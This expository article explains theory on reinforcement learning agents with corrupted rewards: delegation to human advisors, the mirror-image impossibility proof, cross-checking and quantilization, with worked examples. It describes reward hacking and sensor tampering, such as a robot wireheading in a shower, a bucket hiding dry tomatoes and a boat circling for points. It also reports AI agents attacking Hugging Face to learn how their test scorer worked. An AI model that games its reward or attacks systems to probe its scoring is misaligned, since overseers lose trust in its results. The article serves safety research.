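# Delegation as a defense against corrupted rewards and corrupted states

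## Rewards that mislead and advisors who can help

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. Most of its theory assumes that the program can recover from any mistake and that the reward measures what the designers want. Both assumptions hold well enough in many video games. But some mistakes in surgery are irreversible, and a faulty sensor is enough to make the reward wrong. Delegative reinforcement learning is a variant for such cases. The program can let an outside advisor, usually a human, make individual decisions, and it observes what the advisor does.

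Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) that a program with no outside help cannot in general tell false rewards from true ones. The same year, Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, posted the first results on delegation in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In October she followed it with *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, which contains a guarantee for when both rewards and advice become unreliable. Her later workshop paper, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), covers only irreversible mistakes. It omits the result on corruption for lack of space, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2019), so the 2017 posts remain the place to find it.

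### States, rewards and regret

The learning program, which researchers call the agent, interacts with its environment in rounds. At each round the environment is in some state, which for a household robot might include the robot's position, the dirt on the floor and the charge in the battery. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, by convention a number between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in every situation the agent might face.

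A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. A reward n rounds away is multiplied by γ^n. In Kosoy's posts, γ equals e^(−1/t), where t is the horizon, roughly the number of future rounds that matter. With t = 100, a reward 100 rounds away keeps about 37 percent of its weight, and one 500 rounds away keeps less than 1 percent. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ scales it so that a reward of 1 in every round gives a total of 1.

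Regret is how much less the agent gets than the best policy that knows the environment. Suppose a robot can use one of two tools. The left one earns 0.5 per round and the right one earns 1, and the robot spends its first ten rounds on the left tool before it switches for good. It has lost 5 points. With a horizon of 100 rounds, its regret on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.5 × (1 − γ^10), or about 0.048. With a horizon of 1,000 the same ten rounds cost only 0.005. The price of finding out stays fixed while the time in which to profit from it grows, and this is what the theory means by learning: regret on this scale falls toward 0 as the horizon lengthens. In the unscaled sum, total regret may still grow, but more slowly than the horizon. (Everitt and colleagues add up undiscounted rewards to a fixed time instead, which makes no difference to anything in this example.)

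### Traps

The calculation assumes that the robot can put down the wrong tool. A trap is a state from which the agent can never recover the long-term value it has lost. Kosoy uses a very small example to show how much damage one trap does to the theory.

In one environment, the agent starts in a state where action *a* gives a reward of 1 each round for as long as the agent keeps choosing it. If the agent ever takes action *b*, it moves to another state and receives 0 forever, whatever it does next. A second environment is identical except that *a* and *b* are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in has seen nothing that favors either.

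The agent must still act. Suppose it takes *a* in the first round with probability p. In the environment where *b* leads to the trap, the agent falls in with probability 1 − p and loses every reward after the first round, a loss of γ on the 0-to-1 scale. Its regret there is at least (1 − p)γ, and in the swapped environment it is at least pγ. These add up to γ, so in one of the environments regret is at least γ/2, which is about 0.495 for a horizon of 100 and 0.4995 for a horizon of 1,000. Neither patience nor cleverness helps, because the bound holds whatever the agent does after the first round. By then the agent knows which environment it is in, but it has already either avoided the trap or fallen in.

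Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe the same problem as a choice between Heaven and Hell. One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Caution alone doesn't solve this, because an untried action may be the only way to a good outcome. An agent that refuses everything unfamiliar can therefore lose as much as a reckless one. Kosoy's first post calls that failure "Bayesian paranoia".

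Most of the field has dealt with traps by assuming them away. Some proofs require that the agent can always get back to any state it has left. Others reset the agent to its starting point at intervals, or redefine regret so that past errors no longer count. Plaut and colleagues point out that under the redefined regret, an agent that has entered Hell scores as a success, because every action is equally good from there on. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for such guarantees end up entering every trap they encounter if they cover a wide enough class of environments. That may be tolerable in a simulator, but not for a spaceship or for a rescue robot whose training simulation leaves out some detail of the real building.

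### True reward and observed reward

In the trap example, the rewards are accurate, so an agent that receives 0 forever is in fact doing badly. Everitt and colleagues also drop the assumption that rewards are accurate. In one of their examples, standing in the shower short-circuits a household robot's reward sensor, or overflows a memory buffer, and the sensor then reads the maximum.

Their notation separates the true reward, which the designers want maximized, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. A corruption function, which may differ from state to state, maps the true reward to the observed one. It leaves the reward unchanged in the kitchen but turns every true reward into a 1 in the shower. In an invented example, baking cakes has a true reward of 0.8 per round and the sensor reads 0.8, while standing in the shower has a true reward of 0 and the sensor reads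 1. After 100 rounds in the shower, the robot has collected 100 points of observed reward and no true reward. It has no regret as measured by the sensor, but a regret of 80 in true reward, the only measure that matters to the designers.

Ordinary methods can handle a noisy sensor, which reads too high on one occasion and too low on the next, because the errors cancel over many readings. The shower reading is wrong in the same direction every time, so more showers would only confirm it. If the robot suspects the shower reading and goes back to baking, it must also consider that the cake reading may be the false one and that the shower really is as good as it seems. Both hypotheses predict exactly the same readings, so the robot cannot tell which is true. Everitt and colleagues turn this observation into their impossibility theorem.

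Corruption is thus worse than a trap in one respect, though the robot can leave the shower whenever it likes. Falling into Kosoy's trap at least reveals which action was wrong, but the robot can't tell from visiting the shower whether going there was a mistake.

### What can become corrupt

A corrupt state is one in which the observed reward, the observations or the advisor can no longer be relied on. In the shower example, only the reward signal is false. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent always observes its state correctly, so the robot knows it is standing in the shower. A false reward can result from an accident, as it does here, or from the agent's own interference. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists the places where an agent might interfere, including the program code that computes the reward and the machine register that holds it.

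False observations can do the same harm even when the reward mechanism works correctly. In a test world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent waters tomatoes, each of which has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every time step. The reward counts the tomatoes that look watered. One cell contains a bucket, and an agent that walks into it gets the bucket over its head, so every plant looks watered and the reward rises to its maximum while the tomatoes dry out. The count is still correct for what the agent sees. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the extreme version, a "delusion box" that a very capable system builds around itself and its reward function to control everything that reaches either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes the tomato world in a set of tests for agents built on language models.

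The agent has no way to know that it shouldn't stand under the bucket. *AI Safety Gridworlds* points out that, for all the agent can tell, the bucket cell might be an ingenious solution, such as a switch for a sprinkler that waters all the plants at once. A sprinkler and a bucket would give the agent the same observations and the same reward, so only someone who can see the actual tomatoes can tell them apart.

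The advisor can become unreliable too. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions several ways this might happen to a human operator: sabotage of the channel that carries the operator's data to the agent, manipulation of the operator, or replacement of the operator by somebody or something else. Manipulation is probably the hardest for the agent to handle, because the advice still comes from the usual person in the usual form. If the same human scores and advises the agent, a single successful deception corrupts both the reward and the advice. Kosoy's October post lets the advisor and the reward signal fail in the same corrupt states and assumes nothing about how either behaves there.

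### Delegation

No algorithm can get around the two-environment example without prior knowledge. Kosoy does not consider this a demanding requirement, since somebody has the knowledge for any task people can already do. The difficulty is getting that knowledge into the machine. Engineers can write it as a formal specification, but much of what a surgeon or a pilot knows is intuitive and hard to write down. The alternative is to keep the person available while the agent learns.

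In their 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning, García and Fernández trace the idea of a program that learns from outside advice to John McCarthy in 1959. The direct ancestor of delegation is the "ask for help" method in Clouse's University of Massachusetts dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996, cited by later authors as 1997). Clouse's agent could request an action from its advisor, carry it out as if it were its own choice, and learn from the resulting reward. García and Fernández describe two rules for when the agent asked: in a fixed share of rounds spread evenly over training, or when it was uncertain. Clouse took the agent to be uncertain when its estimates of the long-term reward for the best and worst available actions were close together.

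The uncertainty rule has a known weakness in mazes, where almost any step can be undone by another. The true values of all actions are therefore similar, and closeness is little evidence that the agent needs help. The examples above show a second weakness. The rule works well in Kosoy's two environments, where the agent starts with equal estimates for *a* and *b* and so asks at once. It fails in the house with the faulty shower, where a robot that has read a corrupt reward of 1 in the shower and a reward of 0.8 in the kitchen has estimates that are well apart. The rule gives the robot less reason to ask the further apart its estimates are, so the corrupt reward keeps it from asking for help.

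Kosoy keeps Clouse's setting and replaces the rule. In each round the agent either takes an ordinary action or delegates, which is a special action written ⊥. When it delegates, the advisor picks an ordinary action, which affects the environment just as if the agent had taken it. The agent then observes both the new state and the advisor's choice. Each of the agent's hypotheses must describe both the environment and the advisor's behavior, since otherwise the agent could learn nothing from that choice. To Kosoy's knowledge, nobody had proved a regret bound in this setting before. When Plaut and colleagues surveyed the field six years later, they found only one other paper, by Maillard and colleagues in 2019, that used outside help to bound regret in environments with irreversible mistakes.

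In the two-environment example, the agent needs only one delegation to learn which environment it is in, assuming the advisor never walks into a trap. The agent delegates its first round, and the advisor takes *a*. This advisor would not have taken *a* if it led to the trap, so the agent rules out that hypothesis and takes *a* from then on with no regret. It does not have to compare rewards, because the advisor's choice provides all the information it needs.

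The same step looks promising for the household robot. If the advisor keeps baking cakes and stays out of the shower, the robot gains evidence about the shower that did not come through the broken sensor. The strength of this evidence depends on what the robot can assume about its advisor. A person might avoid the shower because its reward is false, out of habit, or because they have never noticed what it does to the sensor. An advisor whom the robot has already deceived might even recommend the shower.

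The benefit of an advisor is fairly clear for traps, because an agent alone could learn which action is fatal only by risking it. For corrupt states, the advisor would have to supply something that no amount of trial and error can produce, and keep supplying it even though the agent's actions can corrupt the advisor.

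## The proof that an unaided agent cannot see through corrupted rewards

A robot choosing between baking cakes and standing in the shower cannot tell from its reward readings which is better, because both hypotheses predict the same readings. Everitt and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. If the designers rule out no form of corruption, every environment has a counterpart in which good and bad states are swapped but the agent observes no difference. No agent can do well in both. Any guarantee for an agent with an advisor therefore has to make one step of this proof fail.

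### A decision process with a false reward

The standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for every current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

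Everitt and colleagues add only a corruption function C to an ordinary Markov decision process, and call the result a corrupt reward Markov decision process. In a state s with true reward R(s), the agent observes C_s(R(s)). If C_s leaves every number unchanged in every state, the model is an ordinary decision process. All sets in the model are finite, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The definition covers bad specifications, accidents and deliberate interference, and the mathematics is the same for all three. In 2016 Amodei and Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. The score counted targets correctly, but the designers wanted the boat to win. In the model, the lagoon is a state with a high observed reward and a true reward of 0, like the shower. An agent that takes over its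 own reward channel also ends up in such a state.

The agent's policy can be any rule, deterministic or random, that maps the history of states and observed rewards to a next action, with no limit on memory or computing power. The agent knows the class of possible environments but not which one it is in. Its worst-case regret is the largest regret, measured in true reward over t rounds, that it suffers in any environment of that class.

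### Every environment has a mirror image

The main impossibility result is Theorem 11 of the paper, a "No Free Lunch" theorem in the tradition of Wolpert and Macready's 1997 results on optimization. Let the possible rewards be evenly spaced from 0 to 1, for example 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Let the class contain every reward function and every corruption function that can be built from these values. Then for any policy, any starting state and any number of rounds,

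worst-case regret of the policy ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy.

The proof starts from an arbitrary environment with true reward R and corruption function C. Its mirror image has the same states, actions and transitions, but the true reward in each state is 1 − R(s). The best states become the worst and the other way round. The mirror image also has its own corruption function, which turns a true reward x into C_s(1 − x). Both new functions belong to the class because the class contains all of them. (The even spacing matters here, since it ensures that 1 − R(s) is a permitted reward whenever R(s) is.)

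In the mirror image, the agent in state s observes C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)), the same reading it would get in the original. The transitions are the same too, so any policy behaves identically in both environments. If the policy makes random choices, each possible history is as likely in one environment as in the other.

Let G be the expected true reward that the policy collects in the original over t rounds. A round worth 0.3 in the original is worth 0.7 in the mirror image, so the policy's expected total in the mirror image is t − G.

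Let M and m be the totals of the best and worst policies in the original environment. Mirroring turns the worst policy into the best one, with a total of t − m. The agent's regret is therefore M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G), or G − m, in the mirror image. These add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so its regret is at least (M − m)/2 in at least one of the two environments. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the original. The theorem follows if we take the original to be the environment where M − m is largest.

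Suppose an agent chooses between two states, A and B, in each of 100 rounds. In the original environment, the true rewards are 0.2 in A and 0.9 in B, and the sensor reports them correctly. In the mirror image, the true rewards are 0.8 in A and 0.1 in B, but the sensor still reads 0.2 and 0.9. The best possible total is 90 in the original and 80 in the mirror image.

| Rounds spent in B | True total, original | Regret, original | True total, mirror | Regret, mirror |
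|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| 70 | 69 | 21 | 31 | 49 |
| 50 | 55 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| 0 | 20 | 70 | 80 | 0 |

The regrets in every row add up to 70. An agent that trusts its sensor has zero regret in the original and the maximum, 70, in the mirror image. An agent that splits its time evenly has a regret of 35 in both, and no policy can guarantee less.

The full class also contains environments with true rewards of 0 and 1, where a bad policy loses all 100 points, so by the theorem every agent's worst-case regret is at least 50. Flipping a coin in each round ignores the rewards and has an expected regret of 50 times the difference between the two true rewards. Its worst case is therefore exactly 50, and no learning algorithm can do better in this example. An agent that always goes where the reading is higher can lose all 100 points.

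The theorem holds even if the environment is easy to navigate and has no traps. Mirroring does not change the transitions, so the agent may know from the start exactly where each action leads. It can also switch between A and B as often as it likes, but after a million rounds it knows no more about which is better than it did after two.

### Treating the reward as evidence

The shower example suggests a different design. Perhaps the agent should treat the reward as evidence about what the designers want, rather than as its goal. A robot built that way would have no reason to seek a high reading for its own sake.

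Everitt and Hutter had tried this a year earlier in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their agent has a prior over utility functions, each a candidate account of how good every state is, and updates the prior when it receives a reward. In their running example, the agent plays chess and gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A sufficiently capable agent could modify its sensor to read 1 instead of playing.

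The simplest version of the evidence-based agent takes each reading at face value, so after a reading of 1 it keeps only the utility functions that give the current state a value of 1. The state's expected utility is then 1. In general, the expected utility after a reading of r is r, so maximizing it is the same as maximizing reward. Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent has no less incentive to tamper than an ordinary reward maximizer.

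They repair it by restricting the agent's actions. For each state it might reach, the agent predicts how likely each sensor reading is, given how its sensors will work there, and how likely each reading would be if the sensors reported the state's true utility. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state the action could lead to. A chess agent that plans to rewire its sensor is nearly certain that it will read a 1 afterward, but much less confident that the resulting board position is a win. The predictions disagree, so the action is forbidden. The designers don't have to list the forms of tampering in advance.

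The repair removes the incentive to tamper. But to show that the agent also learns the right goal, Everitt and Hutter assume that rewards are true unless the agent deliberately deludes itself. They call this assumption very natural, and for a chess program it probably is. It does not hold for the household robot, whose sensor fails by accident when the robot takes a shower, or for the boat that circles in a lagoon, which has not tampered with anything.

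### Few corrupt states and many good ones

The 2017 paper drops that assumption and considers an agent whose hypotheses include accidental corruption. To give it a fair chance, Everitt and colleagues make the task much easier than in Theorem 11. The designers may have certified some states as safe, such as the laboratory where they built the robot. Of the remaining states, which the paper calls risky, at most a fixed number q are corrupt, and the agent knows this. There are no traps, and the agent can stay in any state indefinitely.

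The proof also assumes that good states are plentiful. At least half of the risky states must have a true reward of 1/2 or more, and Everitt and colleagues note that at least a third must reach 2/3. This rules out hopeless cases in which the only good state has a false reward reading of 0 and so looks like all the others. Few real environments are so convenient, and they admit the same about the assumption that the agent can stay put. They make that assumption partly because a negative result is stronger when the task is easy.

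They then compare two agents. Both begin with a prior, a probability for each environment in the class, and update it by Bayes' rule. The observed-reward agent follows the policy with the highest expected observed reward. The true-reward agent follows the policy with the highest expected true reward, so it avoids a state if it concludes that the high reward observed there is probably false. Both are idealizations of methods in use. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, converges in simple settings to the behavior of the observed-reward agent. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the goal from a human's actions, is one attempt to build the true-reward agent.

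Theorem 16 states that for any number n ≥ 2 of risky states, there is a class of environments that meets all these conditions and in which both agents end up with an average regret of 1 − 1/n per round. That is the largest average regret possible in the class, because its true rewards range from 1/n to 1.

In an example of the construction with ten risky states, the agent can move from any of them to any other in one step. The readings are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two of the ten are false. Any certified states have a true reward of 0.1, so moving to one does not help. The observed-reward agent tries every state and settles in the one that reads 1. Suppose that this state's true reward is 0.1, while the state that reads 0.1 has a true reward of 1. The two rewards are swapped, so there are as many good states as the readings indicate. The agent gets 0.1 in every round when it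 could get 1, so its average regret is 0.9.

With 100 risky states and still only two corrupt ones, the same swap gives a higher average regret, 0.99, even though the share of corrupt states has fallen from 20 percent to 2 percent. Having few corrupt states does not protect the agent if its own search leads it to one of them.

### Why the evidence runs out

The true-reward agent knows that such swaps are possible, and Everitt and colleagues concede that its failure may be surprising. Suppose that after visiting all ten states, it assigns 95 percent probability to the hypothesis that every reading is correct. The expected true reward of the state that reads 1 is then at least 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.955. No other state's expected true reward can exceed 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 1, or 0.905, so the agent moves to the state that reads 1 and stays there. If the two states have swapped places, it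 earns 0.1 per round forever.

A different prior would not solve the problem, because whichever state the agent chooses, some environment in the class has the same readings but makes that choice wrong. An agent that distrusts perfect scores might prefer the state that reads 0.9, but the class contains an environment with the same ten readings in which that state's true reward is 0.1 and the state that reads 0.1 has a true reward of 1. An agent that prefers the lowest reading fails in the environment where nothing is corrupt.

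An agent that learns by Bayes' rule will not discover its error, however many observations it makes. The rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the latest observation. The hypothesis that the readings are correct and the hypothesis that they are swapped predict the same observation every time, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. If the first was 19 times as probable as the second when the agent had seen each state once, it is still 19 times as probable after a million visits. Experience only supplies the readings, and the agent has to rely on its prior to interpret them and make its final choice.

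This also explains the theorem's one condition on the prior of the true-reward agent. In at least one environment of the class, some state must have a strictly higher expected true reward than all others once the agent has seen every reading. Otherwise the agent would have no definite preference for the proof to use. For any non-trivial class, the priors that meet this condition have Lebesgue measure 1, so a prior picked at random would almost surely meet it.

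Some highly uniform priors may fail the condition. The two-state example with A and B illustrates this, although it belongs to the wider class of Theorem 11. If the agent gives the original and the mirror image equal probability, the expected true reward is 0.5 in both states and the agent is indifferent between them. This prior technically fails the condition, but a household robot that has no preference between the shower and the kitchen is not much use.

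Theorem 16 is still a worst-case result, so it is only a limited argument against Bayesian methods. By definition, the true-reward agent gets the highest expected true reward that its beliefs allow. If its 95 percent reflects real knowledge about how often sensors fail, settling on the highest reading is sensible and usually works. But the agent has no guarantee that holds in every environment of the class, and it cannot find out when its choice was wrong. The designers would have to put whatever they know about corruption into the prior, because the agent cannot learn it from its rewards.

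### What the theorems assume

Theorem 11 assumes that the agent knows nothing about how its rewards are corrupted. Everitt and colleagues say the result "is not surprising", because when the class contains every corruption function, there is effectively no connection between the observed reward and the true one. A sensor that reports the true reward and one that reports its exact opposite are equally admissible. Engineers always know more than this about their sensors, so the theorem is mainly useful for showing that anyone who proposes a solution has to state what they assume about the link between observed and true reward, since no solution can work without some such assumption.

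The most obvious assumption, that the observed reward is never off by more than some small amount, is false in all the cases that motivated the work, including the shower and the boat race. If it held, an ordinary reward maximizer would do well. For example, if the error were at most 0.05 in either direction, the state with the highest observed reward would be at most 0.1 worse than the best one.

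Designers usually know a good deal about how a sensor fails, but much less about what a capable agent might learn about its own scoring and how it might use that knowledge. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how their test's scorer worked rather than stealing answer keys. A list of possible corrupt states drawn up in advance is unlikely to cover everything that such agents try.

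Instead of knowing more in advance, the agent can be given information that differs between an environment and its mirror image, and it may need very little. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, turns the mirror-image argument into a game with two buttons, exactly one of which pays a point. A scorekeeper reports the result of each press, and for four rounds the reports are accurate. Then the reports reverse. Either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has started to report the opposite of every result, and further presses will never show which. But suppose someone independently checks one later round and finds that the button paid 0, as the scorekeeper reported. Then the scorekeeper is honest and the buttons have swapped.

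A single check is enough because, under the rules of the game, a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round. This is again an assumption about corruption, but a far weaker one than a bound on the error. Reports about one state from several other states can serve as the independent check, and so can a human advisor's actions, as in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*.

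The agent must still draw the right conclusion from the check. Nik Khah gave the game and one verified result to three large open-weight language models and asked each to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, recognized every lying scorekeeper but also called an honest scorekeeper a liar in 38 percent of the cases in which nothing had changed. When the prompt stated what had happened, it classified those same cases correctly every time, so it could understand the question but failed to make the inference. Its accuracy also depended on whether the verified result came from round 5 or round 6, although the round has no bearing on the scorekeeper's honesty.

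Nik Khah also asked the models, in a separate prompt, which of two new buttons pays. On the histories where the two Qwen models in the test had correctly identified a liar, they still took the liar's reports about the new buttons at face value more than 80 percent of the time. Models that can reason at length before they answer may do much better, but the test didn't cover them. The problem doesn't arise in the theory, because a Bayesian agent by definition makes correct use of any information that separates two hypotheses.

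## Two remedies that need no advisor

The verified result in Nik Khah's game is decisive because it is independent of the scorekeeper. The household robot has no independent source, because it learns the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so no reading from the kitchen can contradict the false one. Everitt and colleagues call such states "self-observing", and in ordinary reinforcement learning every state is self-observing.

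Cross-checking and quantilization both leave every decision to the agent. Cross-checking gives the agent evidence about a state while the agent is in a different one. Quantilization makes the agent choose at random among the states that look good, without giving it more evidence.

### Learning about one state from another

Everitt and colleagues call cross-checking decoupled reinforcement learning. In their model, an agent in one state receives a reading about a randomly drawn state, possibly its own. Some readings are blank because the agent can't learn about every state from everywhere. A state is now corrupt if the agent may receive false readings while in it, whichever state those readings are about.

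Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt. In the first state, the agent reads a reward of 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. It gets the same two readings when it moves to the second state. If the true rewards were 1 and 1, the reading of 0 would be false in both places, so both states would be corrupt, which the agent knows is impossible. The same argument rules out 0 and 0, as well as 1 and 0, so the true rewards must be 0 and 1.

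An ordinary agent sees each state's reward only while in that state, so it gets half of these readings, 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. It can rule out only the case where both readings are false, which leaves three possibilities. The second state is at least as good as the first in all three, so the agent would still choose well, but only by luck. If 0.5 were also a possible reward, the agent could read 0.5 and 1 when the true rewards were 0.5 and 0, and it would then choose the wrong state.

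### How many readings are enough

Theorem 19 generalizes the example. Let q be the largest possible number of corrupt states. The agent can learn the true reward of every state in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state the designers have certified as safe or from more than 2q different states.

A reading in a certified state is true by assumption. Without such a reading, the agent takes a majority vote. If q is 2, at most two of five readings about the shower from five different states are false. The rest agree because they are true, so they win the vote. Four readings would not be enough, since two false ones could agree and tie the vote.

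The agent also has to collect the readings by reaching every state and waiting there until the right reading comes up. The proof assumes that there are no traps and shows that even a random walk is enough. Its bound on the expected time is 4D|A|^(2D)|S|³, where D is the expected number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart, |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states. With ten states and four actions, that is about 2 million rounds if D = 2 and about 21 billion if D = 5. A more directed explorer would need far fewer, but the theorem only requires the number to be finite.

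Theorem 20 shows that under the conditions of Theorem 19, the average regret per round of the true-reward agent, which failed badly when it had only its own readings, falls to 0. The proof compares the agent with a two-stage policy that explores until it knows all the true rewards and then runs a standard learning algorithm. Exploration adds a fixed amount of regret, and the standard algorithm's regret grows more slowly than time, so the two-stage policy's average regret goes to 0. If the true-reward agent kept losing a fixed amount per round in some environment, its expected regret would eventually exceed that of the two-stage policy. This is impossible because, by definition, no policy has a higher expected true reward than the true-reward agent.

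The swap that defeated this agent in the ten-state example required only two false readings, one in each swapped state. With cross-checking, the same deception would require false readings about those two states in at least half of the places from which the agent can observe them, which the limit q rules out.

Without the limit, the impossibility theorem applies again. If every state is corrupt in a consistent way, all the readings agree and the agent cannot tell this from a case where nothing is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues consider the limit natural for faulty sensors, since a short circuit in the shower does not affect what the robot hears in the kitchen. The limit is less plausible when the source itself is wrong. A person who is mistaken about the shower will give the same answer in every room, so the vote will be unanimous.

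Several existing methods provide readings of the required kind. In one version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent occasionally receives a careful human evaluation of some situation, and can do so in the certified laboratory. An agent that learns values from stories can be almost anywhere and still hear about any state a story can describe. The household robot could ask someone in the kitchen what standing in the shower is worth. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) later applied the idea to actions, with approval given separately from the action taken.

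Everitt and colleagues expect agents that draw on several sources to be the safest. That holds for an agent that reasons correctly, but more evidence can make a real system worse. Nik Khah tested the language model Llama-3.1-70B on a variant of his game where nothing had changed. The prompt stated that the scorekeeper was honest, but the model still called the scorekeeper a liar in 4 percent of cases. This rose to 29 percent when Nik Khah added a verified result that matched the scorekeeper's report.

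### When all the evidence comes from the corrupt state

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which relies on watching a human act, is a borderline case. A person's choice in the kitchen reveals something about states a few steps away, but little about the rest of the house. For many states, too few places may therefore provide useful evidence for a vote. Everitt and colleagues report that AI safety researchers disagreed about whether such agents are vulnerable. Some argued that an agent that uses its observations only as evidence has no incentive to corrupt them.

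Their counterexample has two states, which are easier to picture as a kitchen and a bathroom. The robot and a person are always in the same room. The robot can take them both to either room with certainty, or it can wait and let the person act. Whenever it waits in the bathroom, it sees the person push the door shut, and half the time they end up in the kitchen anyway.

Two explanations predict exactly what the robot sees. In the first, its camera works, the person wants to stay, and the door swings open half of the time despite the push. In the second, the camera misleads the robot in the bathroom, and the person wants to leave and is pulling at the door, which sticks half of the time. If the robot considers the first explanation more likely, it concludes that the person prefers the bathroom and keeps them both there for good. If the second is true, the robot then has the largest possible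 regret.

The kitchen is not corrupt, but watching the person there does not help the agent. Nothing the person does there affects where the two of them go next, so their actions reveal no preference between the rooms. Everitt and colleagues concede that this example is much more contrived than a shower that fools an ordinary agent, and that agents that learn by watching a human may be less vulnerable. But the example shows that watching a human does not automatically solve the problem. An agent that delegates also learns by watching a human act, so the same doubt applies to it.

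### Choosing at random among the states that look good

Cross-checking is often unavailable because a plain reward signal is much easier to build than a system that understands stories or evaluations. Quantilization needs only the reward signal. Jessica Taylor proposed it as an alternative to agents that maximize, in a paper that MIRI announced in November 2015. A maximizer told to earn money on the stock market has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

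In Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent walks around at random until it has seen every state. It then draws one state at random from all those with an observed reward of at least some threshold δ, goes there and stays. The expected loss is easy to bound if good states are plentiful, in the sense that at least a share 1 − δ of all states reach the threshold. The agent then has at least (1 − δ)|S| states to draw from. At most q of them are corrupt, and at worst these have a true reward of 0. The others are worth at least δ, so the expected true reward per round is at least

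δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|)).

A high threshold makes a successful draw more valuable but leaves fewer good states among which the corrupt ones can hide. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), and with it the average regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

If 0.1 percent of the states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the bound is about 0.06.

In the ten-state example with the swapped rewards, q = 2 gives a threshold of 0.55, so the quantilizer draws from the five states with observed rewards of 0.6 or more. Of these rewards, only the 1 is false. The expected true reward is 0.62, so the regret is 0.38, compared with 0.9 for the two Bayesian agents. With 100 states, the quantilizer's regret falls to about 0.14 because a smaller share of the states is corrupt, whereas the Bayesian agents' regret rose.

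Randomness improves the worst case in the shower and the boat race because the corrupt state is exactly the one that a maximizer prefers, and a random draw breaks this connection. It would achieve nothing if corrupt states were scattered at random. Everitt and colleagues compare the random draw to shuffling the input of Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is slow on certain inputs.

However, the random draw has to be over states, not actions. Suppose one action leads to a good state with a reward just below 1, and a hundred other actions all lead to the same corrupt state, whose observed reward is 1. An agent that occasionally picks a random action will nearly always land in the corrupt state, while a quantilizer with a threshold of 1/2 or less goes to each state half of the time. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* gives some recent evidence that ordinary randomness is not enough.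 In its gridworlds, reinforcement learning widened the gap between observed and true reward, and tuning entropy regularization, which encourages varied choices, did not fix this.

Most tasks do not let an agent collect its reward by standing still, so Everitt and colleagues also define a general quantilizer that draws among whole policies. It requires each policy to get its reward from different states, so that it doesn't draw from many routes to the same corrupt state. The quantilizer also has to estimate the value of every fixed policy in advance, and they call the definition unsuitable for practical use. Its guarantee is also much weaker, because an agent that spends most of its time traveling between good states gets little reward from any of them. They are more hopeful about the boat race, where going in circles scored only about 20 percent more than winning. A quantilizer could accept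 the lower score and draw from a large number of winning policies.

### The gridworld test

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple quantilizer on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps.

With one goal tile, Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.923 and a true reward of 0.009. It found the corrupt tile and stayed there except for occasional random moves. The best quantilizer, with a threshold of 0.2, averaged 0.838 observed and 0.378 true. The standard deviation of its true reward was 0.35, almost as large as the average. A single random draw determines where a quantilizer stays for the rest of a run, so some runs end on the goal tile and others on the corrupt one.

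The table gives the average true rewards. The last column is calculated from the definition. Every threshold tested lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so the agent should always draw evenly from the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Even draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
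| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

The results are close to the calculation for two and four goal tiles, but not for one, where the threshold of 0.8, which the formula gives for 25 states, did worst. Everitt and colleagues do not explain this, and with 100 runs the difference is too large to be chance. The implemented agent probably departs from the definition. In any case, the theorem does not cover this grid, because nearly all tiles are worth 0.1 and good states are scarce.

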